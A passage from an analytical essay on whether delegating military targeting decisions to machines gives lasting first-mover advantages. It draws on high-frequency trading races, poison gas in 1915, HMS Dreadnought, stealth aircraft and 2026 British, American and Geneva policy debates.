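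Automation has also brought benefits. In *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond article, Romero (2015) reports that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the change from human to electronic trading lowered trading costs overall. They criticize competing over the last few microseconds, which doesn't help investors.

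Recent measurements suggest that the race has continued. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) found that the fastest reactions in its exchange data cluster around 29 microseconds. Nearly all of that time is the round trip through the exchange's systems. The firms' computers need only a few microseconds to decide, so deciding faster would gain little. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found trades in Chicago futures within a few microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the public data don't include the failed orders that would confirm it.

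Cryptocurrency exchanges provide some evidence that competition can reduce the prize in a speed race. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured the time between the two steps of a common arbitrage trade. On Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, the largest concentration of trading moved from gaps of 70 to 80 milliseconds to gaps of under 10. Unlike in the 2015 study, the profit per trade also fell, but firms kept getting faster.

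### Why short leads did not end the race

Firms kept paying for speed even though rivals soon caught up, because the prize depends on being faster than the others, however fast everyone is. In the London data, FTSE 100 stocks had about 54,000 races a day at £2 each, a daily prize of about £108,000. Suppose ten equally fast firms share this prize, and each can buy a faster connection for £5,000 a day. The table shows what one firm earns per day.

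| | The other nine keep the old connection | The other nine buy the new one |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm keeps the old connection** | £10,800 | £0 |
| **The firm buys the new one** | £103,000 | £5,800 |

Each firm does better by buying, whatever the others do. If all ten buy on the same morning, none gains a lead, and together they spend £50,000 a day to share the same prize as before. Each still has to buy, because otherwise it would earn nothing. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how markets work, also describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

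This counts against the hope that short leads make restraint possible. By the threshold in the delegation game, two far-sighted firms whose leads last only a month should both hold back. But in trading there are more than two firms, and one defector is enough to restart the race. If each of nine rivals is independently 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all nine do is only 39 per cent. New firms can also enter at any time, and competition law may forbid existing firms from agreeing on a limit.

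The delegation game also has only one step, after which neither side can become any faster. In trading, each upgrade made the next one possible. Firms moved from cables to microwaves, then from software to specialised chips, and now measure some leads in nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A state that could resist one short lead might find it harder to resist a new one every year, especially if it had already accepted most of the drawbacks of delegation.

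The trading record therefore weakens the case for restraint where several states can delegate targeting decisions to machines and the technology keeps improving. But it doesn't support the claim that the first mover wins. Spread Networks had the fastest cable and lost its lead to microwave links, and even the best of the London firms won only about a fifth of the races.

### Batches and deliberate delays

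Budish, Cramton and Shim blame the race on the rule that exchanges process messages one at a time. They propose frequent batch auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive during each interval, treat them as simultaneous, and find a single price at which supply meets demand.

In the earlier example, A would usually have time to cancel its offer before the auction. A rival 10 microseconds faster would benefit only if the Chicago price jumped so late that the rival could respond before the auction and A could not. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, this would happen in about one in 10,000 jumps. Even then, the nine buyers would have to outbid one another, which would push the price close to $100.10 and leave A with little or no loss. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim also argued that batch auctions would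 make small flash crashes less likely, because firms could safely offer to trade more at each price.

A deliberate delay is a smaller change. If an exchange delays orders to take an existing offer but processes cancellations at once, A can cancel its offer before another trader takes it. Delaying every message equally doesn't help A, because the fastest message still arrives first. Aquilina and colleagues list delay proposals from five exchanges between 2015 and 2019. One of them, the American exchange IEX, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update certain orders whose prices follow the wider market. US regulators rejected a proposal from another, Cboe, in 2020.

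Experience with batches is limited. The Taiwan Stock Exchange showed that a large stock market can work in batches by running auctions every five seconds, but it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) models auctions every second on Ethereum, a blockchain that normally groups transactions every twelve seconds. It also cites research showing that a faster exchange can sometimes help firms like A by letting them update their offers sooner. The best interval may therefore vary between markets.

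Another remedy is to sell priority openly. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) studies a blockchain platform that lets traders bid for the right to go first. The firms still compete, but they pay the platform instead of buying faster equipment.

Even a sound remedy can fail if no one has a reason to adopt it. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* cites research explaining that established exchanges have kept continuous trading because they earn money by selling fast connections and data. The trading firms that win the races also want to keep the present rules. In war, defence contractors and the branches of an army that operate the fastest weapons could have similar reasons to oppose a limit on speed.

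### Where the comparison with war breaks down

A regulator can force all trading firms to slow down at once. States have no such authority above them, as Scharre stresses, so they would have to agree on limits themselves and check that others kept to them. But unlike trading firms, they can negotiate openly without breaking competition law. The most dangerous rivalries also involve only a few states, which makes agreement easier than it would be among dozens of firms.

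A lead can also be worth far more in war, because a firm that loses a £2 race can try again a minute later, while a ship's captain may not get a second chance. But in most fighting, speed matters less than it does on an exchange. A message that arrives 5 microseconds early takes the whole prize, whereas a drone that leaves five seconds early on a ten-minute flight usually gains almost nothing. The trading race is therefore a better model for missile defence and close air combat than for the drone war in Ukraine or the bombing of Iran.

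Trading firms can stay in business without being the fastest. In the London races, firms outside the fastest six made 58 per cent of the offers that others took. They could charge enough on their other trades to cover the losses. A slower army might likewise accept some losses to faster machines and make up for them with numbers, armour or decoys.

Trading computers also receive clean data and don't have to identify civilians. A rushed weapon can do much more harm than a rushed trading program. Scharre warns that states may cut corners on testing to field AI before their rivals. He cites the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem that later contributed to a crash killing 19 people.

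When trading machines go wrong, exchanges can stop them. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes. An automatic circuit breaker in Chicago paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Scharre's essay in Foreign Policy notes that battlefields have no circuit breakers. The pause worked because it stopped every trader in that market at once, whereas an army that paused its own machines during a missile attack would only give the enemy a lead.

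## Poison gas, HMS Dreadnought and stealth aircraft: how long earlier first movers stayed ahead

Trading firms can buy the same chips and connections, so they soon match one another. With weapons, the time rivals take to catch up varies much more. Germany used lethal gas on the Western Front five months before Britain did. Britain had HMS Dreadnought, a new kind of battleship, nearly three years before Germany had a ship of that kind. The United States fought with stealth aircraft in 1991, and China did not put one into service until 2017.

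First movers stayed ahead for such different lengths of time in these three cases that the cases can't show how long a typical lead lasts, and none of them involved a machine deciding when to fire. But the differences can give some idea of what makes a lead long or short.

### Chlorine at Ypres, 1915

At about five in the afternoon on 22 April 1915, German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres released 171 tonnes of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French trenches. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it sinks into trenches, and breathing it fills the lungs with fluid. The French had no masks, and many fled, leaving a gap about six kilometres wide in their line. A later estimate puts French deaths from gas that April at 800 to 1,400, compared with the 5,000 dead the Allies reported at the time.

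The Germans took two villages, 2,000 prisoners and 51 guns and dug in, although they might have reached Ypres almost unopposed. Erich von Falkenhayn, the head of the German army, wanted the attack mainly to cover the transfer of troops to the Eastern Front, so he had little reason to keep a large force ready to exploit it. The infantry also had to stay well behind the cloud, with only damp cotton pads for protection. Another gas attack during the battle opened a 1.4-kilometre gap within an hour, but few Germans dared to enter it, and Canadian and British troops retook the position.

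By 24 April, two days after the first German attack, soldiers had orders to urinate on a handkerchief and breathe through it, but this first countermeasure helped too little to save the village they were defending. By July they had masks that worked reasonably well. Britain released its own gas at Loos on 25 September, 156 days after the first German attack, and it did not produce a breakthrough either. The British lost about 59,000 men at Loos and the Germans about 26,000. When Germany attacked the British in December with phosgene, a deadlier gas, the British held their line.

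With the example payoffs from the delegation game and one-month periods, a five-month lead is worth +2.3 to the first mover. If masks end the lead after three months, moving first is worth −1.9. Germany also bore some of the cost *c* before the attack began, when shellfire broke open some of the cylinders, killing three men and wounding fifty.

Germany's advantage from poison gas was greatest in the first few hours, which it used for what was partly an experiment. Any army with an untried weapon must similarly choose between using a few, which reveals the secret for a small gain, and waiting until it has thousands, which risks the enemy learning of the weapon or using its own first. Russia similarly let Ukraine see its self-targeting software at Zaporizhzhia by using it on only a handful of drones.

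However, a larger attack might not have won the war. Gas caused between 18,000 and 22,500 Russian casualties in a battle that began on 31 May near Bolimów, in Poland, but the Germans gained very little ground and their advance on Warsaw stalled.

### HMS Dreadnought, 1906

A battleship of 1900 carried a few heavy guns and many lighter ones. Navies were beginning to practise firing at about 6,000 yards. At that range gunners had to correct their aim by watching their shells splash, and the splashes from the lighter guns hid those from the heavy ones. HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in December 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns, plus only small weapons to fend off torpedo boats. Steam turbines made it the fastest battleship in the world. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) puts its firepower at two to three times that of an earlier battleship.

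Britain had good reason to expect that others would build such a ship if it did not. An Italian designer had published the idea in 1903. Japan started building one five months before Britain did, but ran short of guns and fitted only four of the twelve heavy ones it had planned. The United States began designing one in 1904. Britain had the world's strongest shipbuilding industry and finished Dreadnought in fourteen months. In the delegation game, a side certain that its rival will move loses less by moving at once than by waiting, even if the lead will be short.

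But Dreadnought made every older battleship obsolete, and Britain had the most to lose. Suppose a navy with 40 battleships faces one with 20, and a new design makes all 60 worthless. If the larger navy builds the first new ship, its lead falls from 20 ships to one. Outbuilding its rival by two ships a year, it would need almost ten years to restore the old lead. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Horowitz's 2010 book, reports his finding that the new design helped Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because Germany had no large old fleet to rebuild or abandon.

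Germany commissioned its first equivalent, SMS Nassau, in October 1909, two years and ten months after Dreadnought. It carried twelve 11-inch guns but still used piston engines. Germany could have been quicker, since its navy knew of the all-big-gun idea in 1903, according to Gilli and Gilli, but its yards kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy's building programme, feared that more expensive ships would lose him political support, and he obstructed research on turbines. German companies still matched British turbines by 1910 or 1911. Six inches of armour from the German firm Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate.

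In 1914 Britain still had more dreadnoughts than Germany, though probably not better ones. At Jutland in 1916, the largest naval battle of the war, 28 British dreadnoughts met 16 German ones. Gilli and Gilli count 117 British hits, or 2.45 per cent of shots, and 83 German hits, or 2.3 per cent. The two fleets were about equally accurate, and Britain's advantage came from building more ships.

Dreadnought missed Jutland because it was being refitted, and its only significant action was to ram and sink a submarine. Britain and Germany were at peace during the years when Germany had no comparable ship. If there is a 5 per cent chance of war beginning in any given year, the chance of one beginning during a three-year lead is about 14 per cent. A government that moves first in peacetime has to allow for the likelihood that its lead will end before a war begins.

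### Stealth aircraft and guided bombs since 1991

In January 1991 an American-led coalition began a six-week war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. F-117 stealth aircraft bombed Baghdad from the first night, and Iraq shot none of them down.

A stealth aircraft's shape and coating reflect very little of a radar's signal back to the radar. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the strength of the aircraft's reflection, so making the reflection 10,000 times weaker cuts the range by a factor of ten, for example from 200 kilometres to 20. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 200 kilometres in just over 13 minutes and 20 kilometres in 80 seconds. Stealth therefore gives the attacker the same advantage as a faster aircraft would, because the defender has much less time to respond.

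The F-117s also dropped laser-guided bombs, which can hit a single building. Fewer than one in ten of the coalition's bombs were guided, but the guided ones attracted most of the attention. Foreign armies studied the war closely.

China tried hard to catch up. According to Gilli and Gilli, its hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took some 50 terabytes of data, including designs for stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999. It began work on the J-20 stealth fighter in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22 and 26 years after the Gulf War. The J-20 was easier to detect than the F-22 from the side and rear and had weak engines, although China had spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. This evidence ends in early 2019, so it can't show how much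 of the gap remained in 2026.

Serbia found a partial countermeasure much sooner, shooting down an F-117 with an old Soviet missile eight years after the Gulf War. That single loss did not make stealth useless, and the United States continued to build stealth aircraft.

Precision proved easier to copy than stealth. An army in Ukraine can now hit a single vehicle with a drone that costs about $500, without copying any of the American equipment of 1991. The American lead in guided weapons lasted a long time, but much of it disappeared once cheap cameras, radios and motors were widely available.

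| First move | Early countermeasure | Rival's equivalent | What the lead brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine, April 1915 | Wet cloths in two days, better masks by July | Britain, after five months | A few kilometres of ground |
| HMS Dreadnought, December 1906 | Torpedoes, which navies already had | Germany, after two years and ten months | Nothing in battle, because there was no war |
| Stealth in the Gulf War, January 1991 | One F-117 shot down in 1999 | China, after 26 years, with an inferior aircraft | Safer and more effective air attacks |

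The United States' lead in stealth aircraft, the longest of these leads, did not bring it victory in every war. The Taliban had neither stealth aircraft nor a defence against them, yet they regained control of Afghanistan in 2021 after fighting the United States for twenty years.

### Why stealth was harder to copy than battleships

Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts may interfere with each other, so the number of possible conflicts grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

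Small errors, such as three screw heads sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch, can also make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. The F-117's shape made it so unstable that it couldn't fly without software making constant corrections, and that software drew on more than twenty years of work.

Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such errors is tacit: people gain it through experience and can't fully write it down. Gilli and Gilli quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who concluded that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material from its own nuclear warheads because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. In the 1900s, by contrast, a good engineer could understand a new machine by taking it apart,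 and a factory could often make it with tools it already owned.

This argument faces two good objections if it is used more widely. The first, from a 2019 column in The Diplomat, is that much of the military technology that spreads, such as cruise missiles, is far easier to master than a stealth fighter. The second is that Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, whereas the F-22 required new ones. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis' reply to the military analyst Robert Farley, discusses this second objection. If it is right, the two cases differ in how new the technology was as well as in when it appeared, and a modern weapon assembled from existing parts might still spread quickly.

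Horowitz puts more weight on the buyer. In his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. In the middle of the nineteenth century, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Prussia gained an organisational lead by being the first to work out how to combine them to move and direct large armies, and its rivals then had to reorganise in turn.

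Reorganising can be difficult even when the weapon costs almost nothing. Horowitz found that older terrorist groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not take up suicide bombing. It would have required them to change how they recruited, trained and planned, whereas Al-Qaeda, a newer group, had less to change.

The theory also explains why many states don't try to match an innovation. Aircraft carriers are expensive and very hard to operate well, so most countries that worry about facing them have bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead.

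### Whether machine delegation is easy to copy

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, described two ways military AI might develop. If it stays close to commercial AI, companies and open-source software will spread it around the world, and the first army to use it will gain little from being first. If the most useful versions come from purely military research, as stealth did, they will be harder to copy and the first mover will keep its lead longer. Horowitz thought it was too early to tell which would happen.

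Both have since happened, to different parts of the technology. Permission to fire is the easiest part to copy, because it may be a single software setting. Horowitz notes that an autonomous version of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone, would look the same from the outside as the remotely piloted one. Computing is not a great obstacle either. Training a complex program takes a lot of expensive hardware, but running it takes far less, and Russia's self-targeting drones run theirs on computers that cost a few hundred dollars.

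Training data is harder to obtain. Consumer photo software is trained on many pictures of lorries but few aerial photographs of missile launchers under camouflage nets. An army at war collects such pictures every day, but in peacetime it has to stage, simulate or buy them. The data also goes out of date when the enemy repaints or replaces its vehicles. In May 2026, Horowitz said on the national security podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026) that the quality of military AI depends on the data and the use. He was especially concerned about nuclear applications, which have to rely on simulated data because there are no records of a nuclear war.

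The sensor network is probably the hardest part. A force that wants machines to fire within seconds across a whole front needs radars, drones, satellites and launchers that share one accurate picture of the battle. It also has to tell its own units apart from the enemy's. Patriot batteries failed to do this in 2003, when there were far fewer aircraft, with much better radios, than there would be in a drone swarm. Engineers must make these parts work together, and much of what they learn is tacit. Gilli and Gilli expected autonomy to make weapons more complex and therefore harder to imitate. They published an earlier version of this argument, about advanced drones, in War on the Rocks.

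The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits this division fairly well. Russia and Ukraine build their drones mostly from commercial parts, and have tended to match each other's within about two years. Large networks have taken much longer. Maven was a programme for analysing drone video in 2018, and it took about eight more years to become the system American staff used to plan the strikes on Iran. Even then, the Minab strike showed that some of the military's databases were not connected. Britain, a close American ally with access to much of the same technology, was still developing its own targeting network in 2026.

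Experts also disagree about whether militaries are adopting AI quickly. In August 2025 Horowitz and Radha Iyengar Plumb asked in the title of an article for the Council on Foreign Relations whether the Pentagon was slowing adoption. In February 2026 he and Lauren Kahn published another, "Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation". The two are compatible, because armies can be slow to adopt AI and still move faster than diplomats.

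A military that delegates targeting to machines in a single cheap drone is therefore likely to stay ahead for months or a few years, as the first movers did with chlorine and Dreadnought. If it delegated targeting across its whole force, its lead could resemble the one in stealth aircraft, and it would lose that lead in stages as its rival copied the easy parts first.

Suppose the drones provide half of the advantage and take a rival two years to copy, while the network provides the other half and takes ten. The table uses the example payoffs from the delegation game, with one-year periods.

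| How the lead ends | Value of moving first |
|---|---|
| All of it lasts ten years | +9.5 |
| Half ends after two years, half after ten | +2.6 |
| Half ends after two years, half after four | −2.0 |

The last row could describe a rival that never builds its own network but learns to jam or destroy its enemy's. An enemy can locate radars and radio relays whenever they transmit, so it has many more targets in a large network than in a drone flying alone. For a poorer state, attacking the network would be like buying submarines instead of carriers.

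The time needed to reorganise is the hardest to estimate. Horowitz observed that the American military readily accepted software for sorting drone video because it threatened nobody's position. The US Air Force, whose leaders are mostly fighter pilots, was more hesitant about drones, and the military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off and land on a carrier by itself. Delegating the decision to fire would take authority from officers at every level, so they are likely to resist it more strongly.

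Horowitz sees reasons for nearly every type of government to develop military AI. Democracies could put fewer soldiers at risk, and autocracies, which distrust their own people, could rely on fewer of them to fight. The caution of Chinese military writers suggests that such distrust doesn't always lead governments to prefer machines. The age of the organisation may matter more than the type of government. Ukraine has created a separate branch for unmanned systems, which has no fighter pilots to displace. A new force like this could delegate decisions to machines sooner than an established air force that has better software.

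## Britain, the United States and the Geneva talks: how governments have acted on the claim

The United States is also setting up a new organisation for unmanned weapons. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Britain spent much of that year reconsidering whether a person must always choose the target. Officials in both countries pointed to what they expect their adversaries to do, so their statements may show whether governments believe the first-mover claim or only fear that others do.

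### What British policy allows

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out a policy in 2022 that weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean much less than a person approving each shot. The ministry wrote that a person could supervise the weapon as it operates, or control it by setting its limits in advance. If a commander tells a drone to attack any tank it finds in a ten-kilometre square between noon and one o'clock, he has set limits and so may have complied with the policy, but he has delegated every engagement decision in that hour.

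Britain's defence ministry began a review in February 2026. In May Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said in Riga that Britain must be able to remove the human when necessary, because its adversaries would not accept the same restrictions. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek summary of the Financial Times report, adds that Carns saw no conflict with existing policy. He was probably right, because the ministry had defined human involvement so loosely. He also said that some British missile systems could already find and attack targets with limited human intervention.

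Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that removing people could put existing legal frameworks under heavy pressure. The Greek article also mentions that two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake that May. Whether or not software was to blame, the accident shows that a stray weapon can cause damage in a friendly country.

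Carns's remarks are weak evidence of what Britain will do next, because the government changed soon afterwards. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister over the summer, and Wes Streeting became the third defence secretary in a few months, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026).

On 13 November the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported on slides about the Digital Targeting Web, Britain's planned network for connecting sensors to weapons. The slides used the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". Carns had described the opposite, with people normally involved and the machine acting alone in exceptional cases. If commanders treat 5 per cent of 1,000 engagements as exceptional, people decide 950 of them under the arrangement Carns described and 50 under the one on the slides.

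However, the phrase may refer to tasks other than the decision to fire. A targeting network also passes data between radars, compares the available launchers and warns nearby units. If software does all this by default and an officer still approves each shot, the army has not delegated any engagement decisions. But a queue for approval may then build up, because a faster network sends the same officers more targets.

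In January 2026 Britain's Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will work for four years on decision-support software for Asgard, an army programme for finding and striking targets more quickly. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that the contracts cover the "Decide" part of the ministry's Sense-Decide-Effect cycle.

The ministry also still says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon". The scope of that promise depends on how "autonomous" is defined. British doctrine in 2017 reserved the word for systems that could understand a commander's broader intent, so even the radar-hunting Harpy counted as only automated.

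### What the American directive requires

American policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot either. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment can include the decision to send the weapon into a particular area.

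Even officers who work on such weapons have misunderstood US policy. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for defences against drones, said it required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong".

The directive mainly regulates how weapons are approved. It requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts behaving in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against very fast or very large attacks are exempt from that review, which is consistent with how Phalanx and Patriot have been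 used.

Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons made approval easier to get by explaining the procedure more clearly. Mary Wareham, who has long campaigned for a ban on these weapons, said it was "not a policy of self-restraint".

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the argument that followed in Washington about whether the existing safeguards were adequate. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

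Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected in a letter to Hegseth, warning that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened their testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Legislative text in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the defense secretary to report waivers of the directive, which would let Congress object but would not in itself stop the weapon.

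### Speed and risk in American plans

In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning systems that don't quite do what people want. For delegation, this amounts to a claim that *a*, the advantage of being faster, is larger than *c*, the harm from accidents and lost control.

The Pentagon may not know how large *c* is. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials in charge of ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's own principles for responsible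 AI (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten were a small sample of the more than 300 under way. But the office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, or one person for every hundred projects. A department that doesn't monitor its systems will tend to underestimate *c*, because it won't hear about mistakes that cause no public scandal.

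In April the military also revised its targeting doctrine, the official guide to how American forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the new version, but Bloomberg described it in June in an article that NDTV carried under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the article, a new chapter describes a move from systems in which a human starts an action (a human "in the loop") to ones in which AI starts it and a human monitors (a human "on the loop"). The chapter also suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

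The same document cautions against relying on AI output without human oversight, calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying them, and makes commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent mistakes, for example by checking each target against public maps. At Minab, where the database was years out of date, such a check might have shown the school.

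A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. In its automatic mode, Phalanx selects and strikes targets autonomously. The official's statement can be accurate only if "AI" excludes older software that follows fixed rules, or if shooting down a missile isn't a critical decision.

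Trump's memorandum requires that no company be able to block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This makes military sense, since no commander wants a supplier to switch off his equipment in a battle. But it also removes one possible check on delegating decisions to machines, and leaves the choice almost entirely to the government. Anthropic, whose language model the Pentagon used in the war with Iran, had argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

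The plans for the new command focus more on cost and numbers than on faster decisions. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its approved mission includes building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange". Hegseth said the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt", not that one type of drone wins wars (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*). This is close to the second reading of the Ukrainian record, in which an army benefits from a series of short leads.

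Hegseth named the project to create the command after Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in 1415. Vincent points out that France won the war about 38 years later. The command should reach its first operational stage by October 2027, a year after the announcement, which gives rivals plenty of notice.

### The Geneva conference

Diplomats have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one objector can block a decision. If each of 120 states were independently 99 per cent likely to accept a proposal, there would be only about a 30 per cent chance that all of them would accept it.

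In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to agree on the elements of a possible instrument, without settling whether it would be a treaty or something weaker. The experts adopted a text in September 2026, and the members met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with it. Seven states made a proposal, which met objections. The conference agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028, but did not decide that it would be legally binding.

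Russia was an obstacle in the Geneva talks, but accounts differ on how far the United States and Israel were too. The disagreement matters for judging motives because a state that can rely on another's objection does not need to reveal its own.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Even if the new talks succeed on time, governments will have spent five years on the elements and wording of an instrument. In Ukraine, each side usually matched or countered the other's advances within about two years. Negotiators who write rules for a particular kind of drone may therefore find that armies have stopped using it. This is a good reason to write rules about human decisions rather than hardware.

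China has said that it favours prohibiting some of these weapons. In a working paper submitted to the expert group in July 2022, it proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It listed five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
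- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops in ways that people did not expect.

If the ban applies only to weapons with all five characteristics, it will cover very few. A self-targeting drone with a fixed list of target types doesn't learn in flight, and a recall signal would let someone stop it. China could therefore support such a ban and still delegate nearly every engagement decision. The paper shows a preference for keeping options open, as does Britain's denial that it intends to build a fully autonomous weapon.

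### What the statements reveal about payoffs

A minister who says that adversaries won't keep humans in the loop is making a prediction that fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. Only a government's behaviour towards a rival that it believed was keeping humans in the loop would show which game it was in, because it would do the same only in an assurance game.

Few officials have discussed that situation. The table sets out the closest they have come.

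| Source of the statement | If rivals delegate | If rivals hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Carns, May 2026 | Britain must be able to remove the human | Not stated, though he wants people involved as a rule |
| Senior American military leaders, in a congressional summary | The United States may have to build autonomous weapons | Not stated |
| American targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Complete autonomy may become necessary | The speed of war might still be a reason for it |
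| Trump's memorandum, June 2026 | Keep a decisive lead in AI | Keep a decisive lead in AI |

The second row comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, which reports the view that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A government that expects to be "compelled" presumably would rather not develop them. This is only weak evidence of an assurance game, since politicians often describe what they want to do as forced on them.

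Trump's memorandum, by contrast, promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and does not suggest that the United States would settle for equality if others showed restraint. A government that wants a lead whatever its rivals do has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. But the promise covers AI for intelligence, planning and logistics as well as weapons, and the United States could have a large lead in all of these without letting a machine decide when to fire.

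Hegseth's view that slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment seems more decisive, because it implies that *a* is greater than *c*. But that ranking is decisive only for a single period. If leads are short, he could be right about *a* and *c* and still be playing an assurance game.

A government's conduct is somewhat better evidence than its statements. Iran had no known ability to fight at machine speed in 2026, so the United States was facing a slower rival. If the United States had wanted a speed lead for its own sake, it could have used this opportunity to delegate targeting decisions to machines, yet Admiral Cooper said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. But most American targets were buildings, and delegation would have saved almost no time against them. The war therefore shows only that the United States doesn't delegate when there is little to gain, which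 would be expected in either game.

Ukraine's conduct fits neither game easily. Russia was reportedly testing drones that chose their own targets by May 2025, but in June 2026 Ukraine's rules still prohibited fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. A player in either game should have responded by delegating targeting decisions too. Perhaps Ukraine's software wasn't ready, or its commanders thought accidents would do more harm than the lead was worth. In the second case, *c* is greater than *a*, and a government can keep humans in targeting decisions whatever its enemy does. Fedorov's claim that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in Crimea suggests any such judgment was changing by the summer.

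Positions on a treaty are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In both games, each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual delegation, so both kinds of government should welcome a treaty that inspectors could enforce. A government that opposed such a treaty would show that it expects to keep its lead or thinks machines make fewer mistakes. But nobody in Geneva has been able to offer one, because delegation is hard to verify. A government can reject the available treaties simply because it doubts others would obey them.

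### The argument that restraint invites defeat

Carns's argument requires only that a side unable to delegate might lose to one that can, not that the first side to delegate wins. In the delegation game, the loss from being unprepared can be large. Suppose Britain would need four periods to respond to a rival's move. If it waits and the rival moves first, its loss is 16.9, compared with 10 if it had delegated at once. If Britain prepares the software and training in advance and can respond in one period, the loss from waiting falls to 12.

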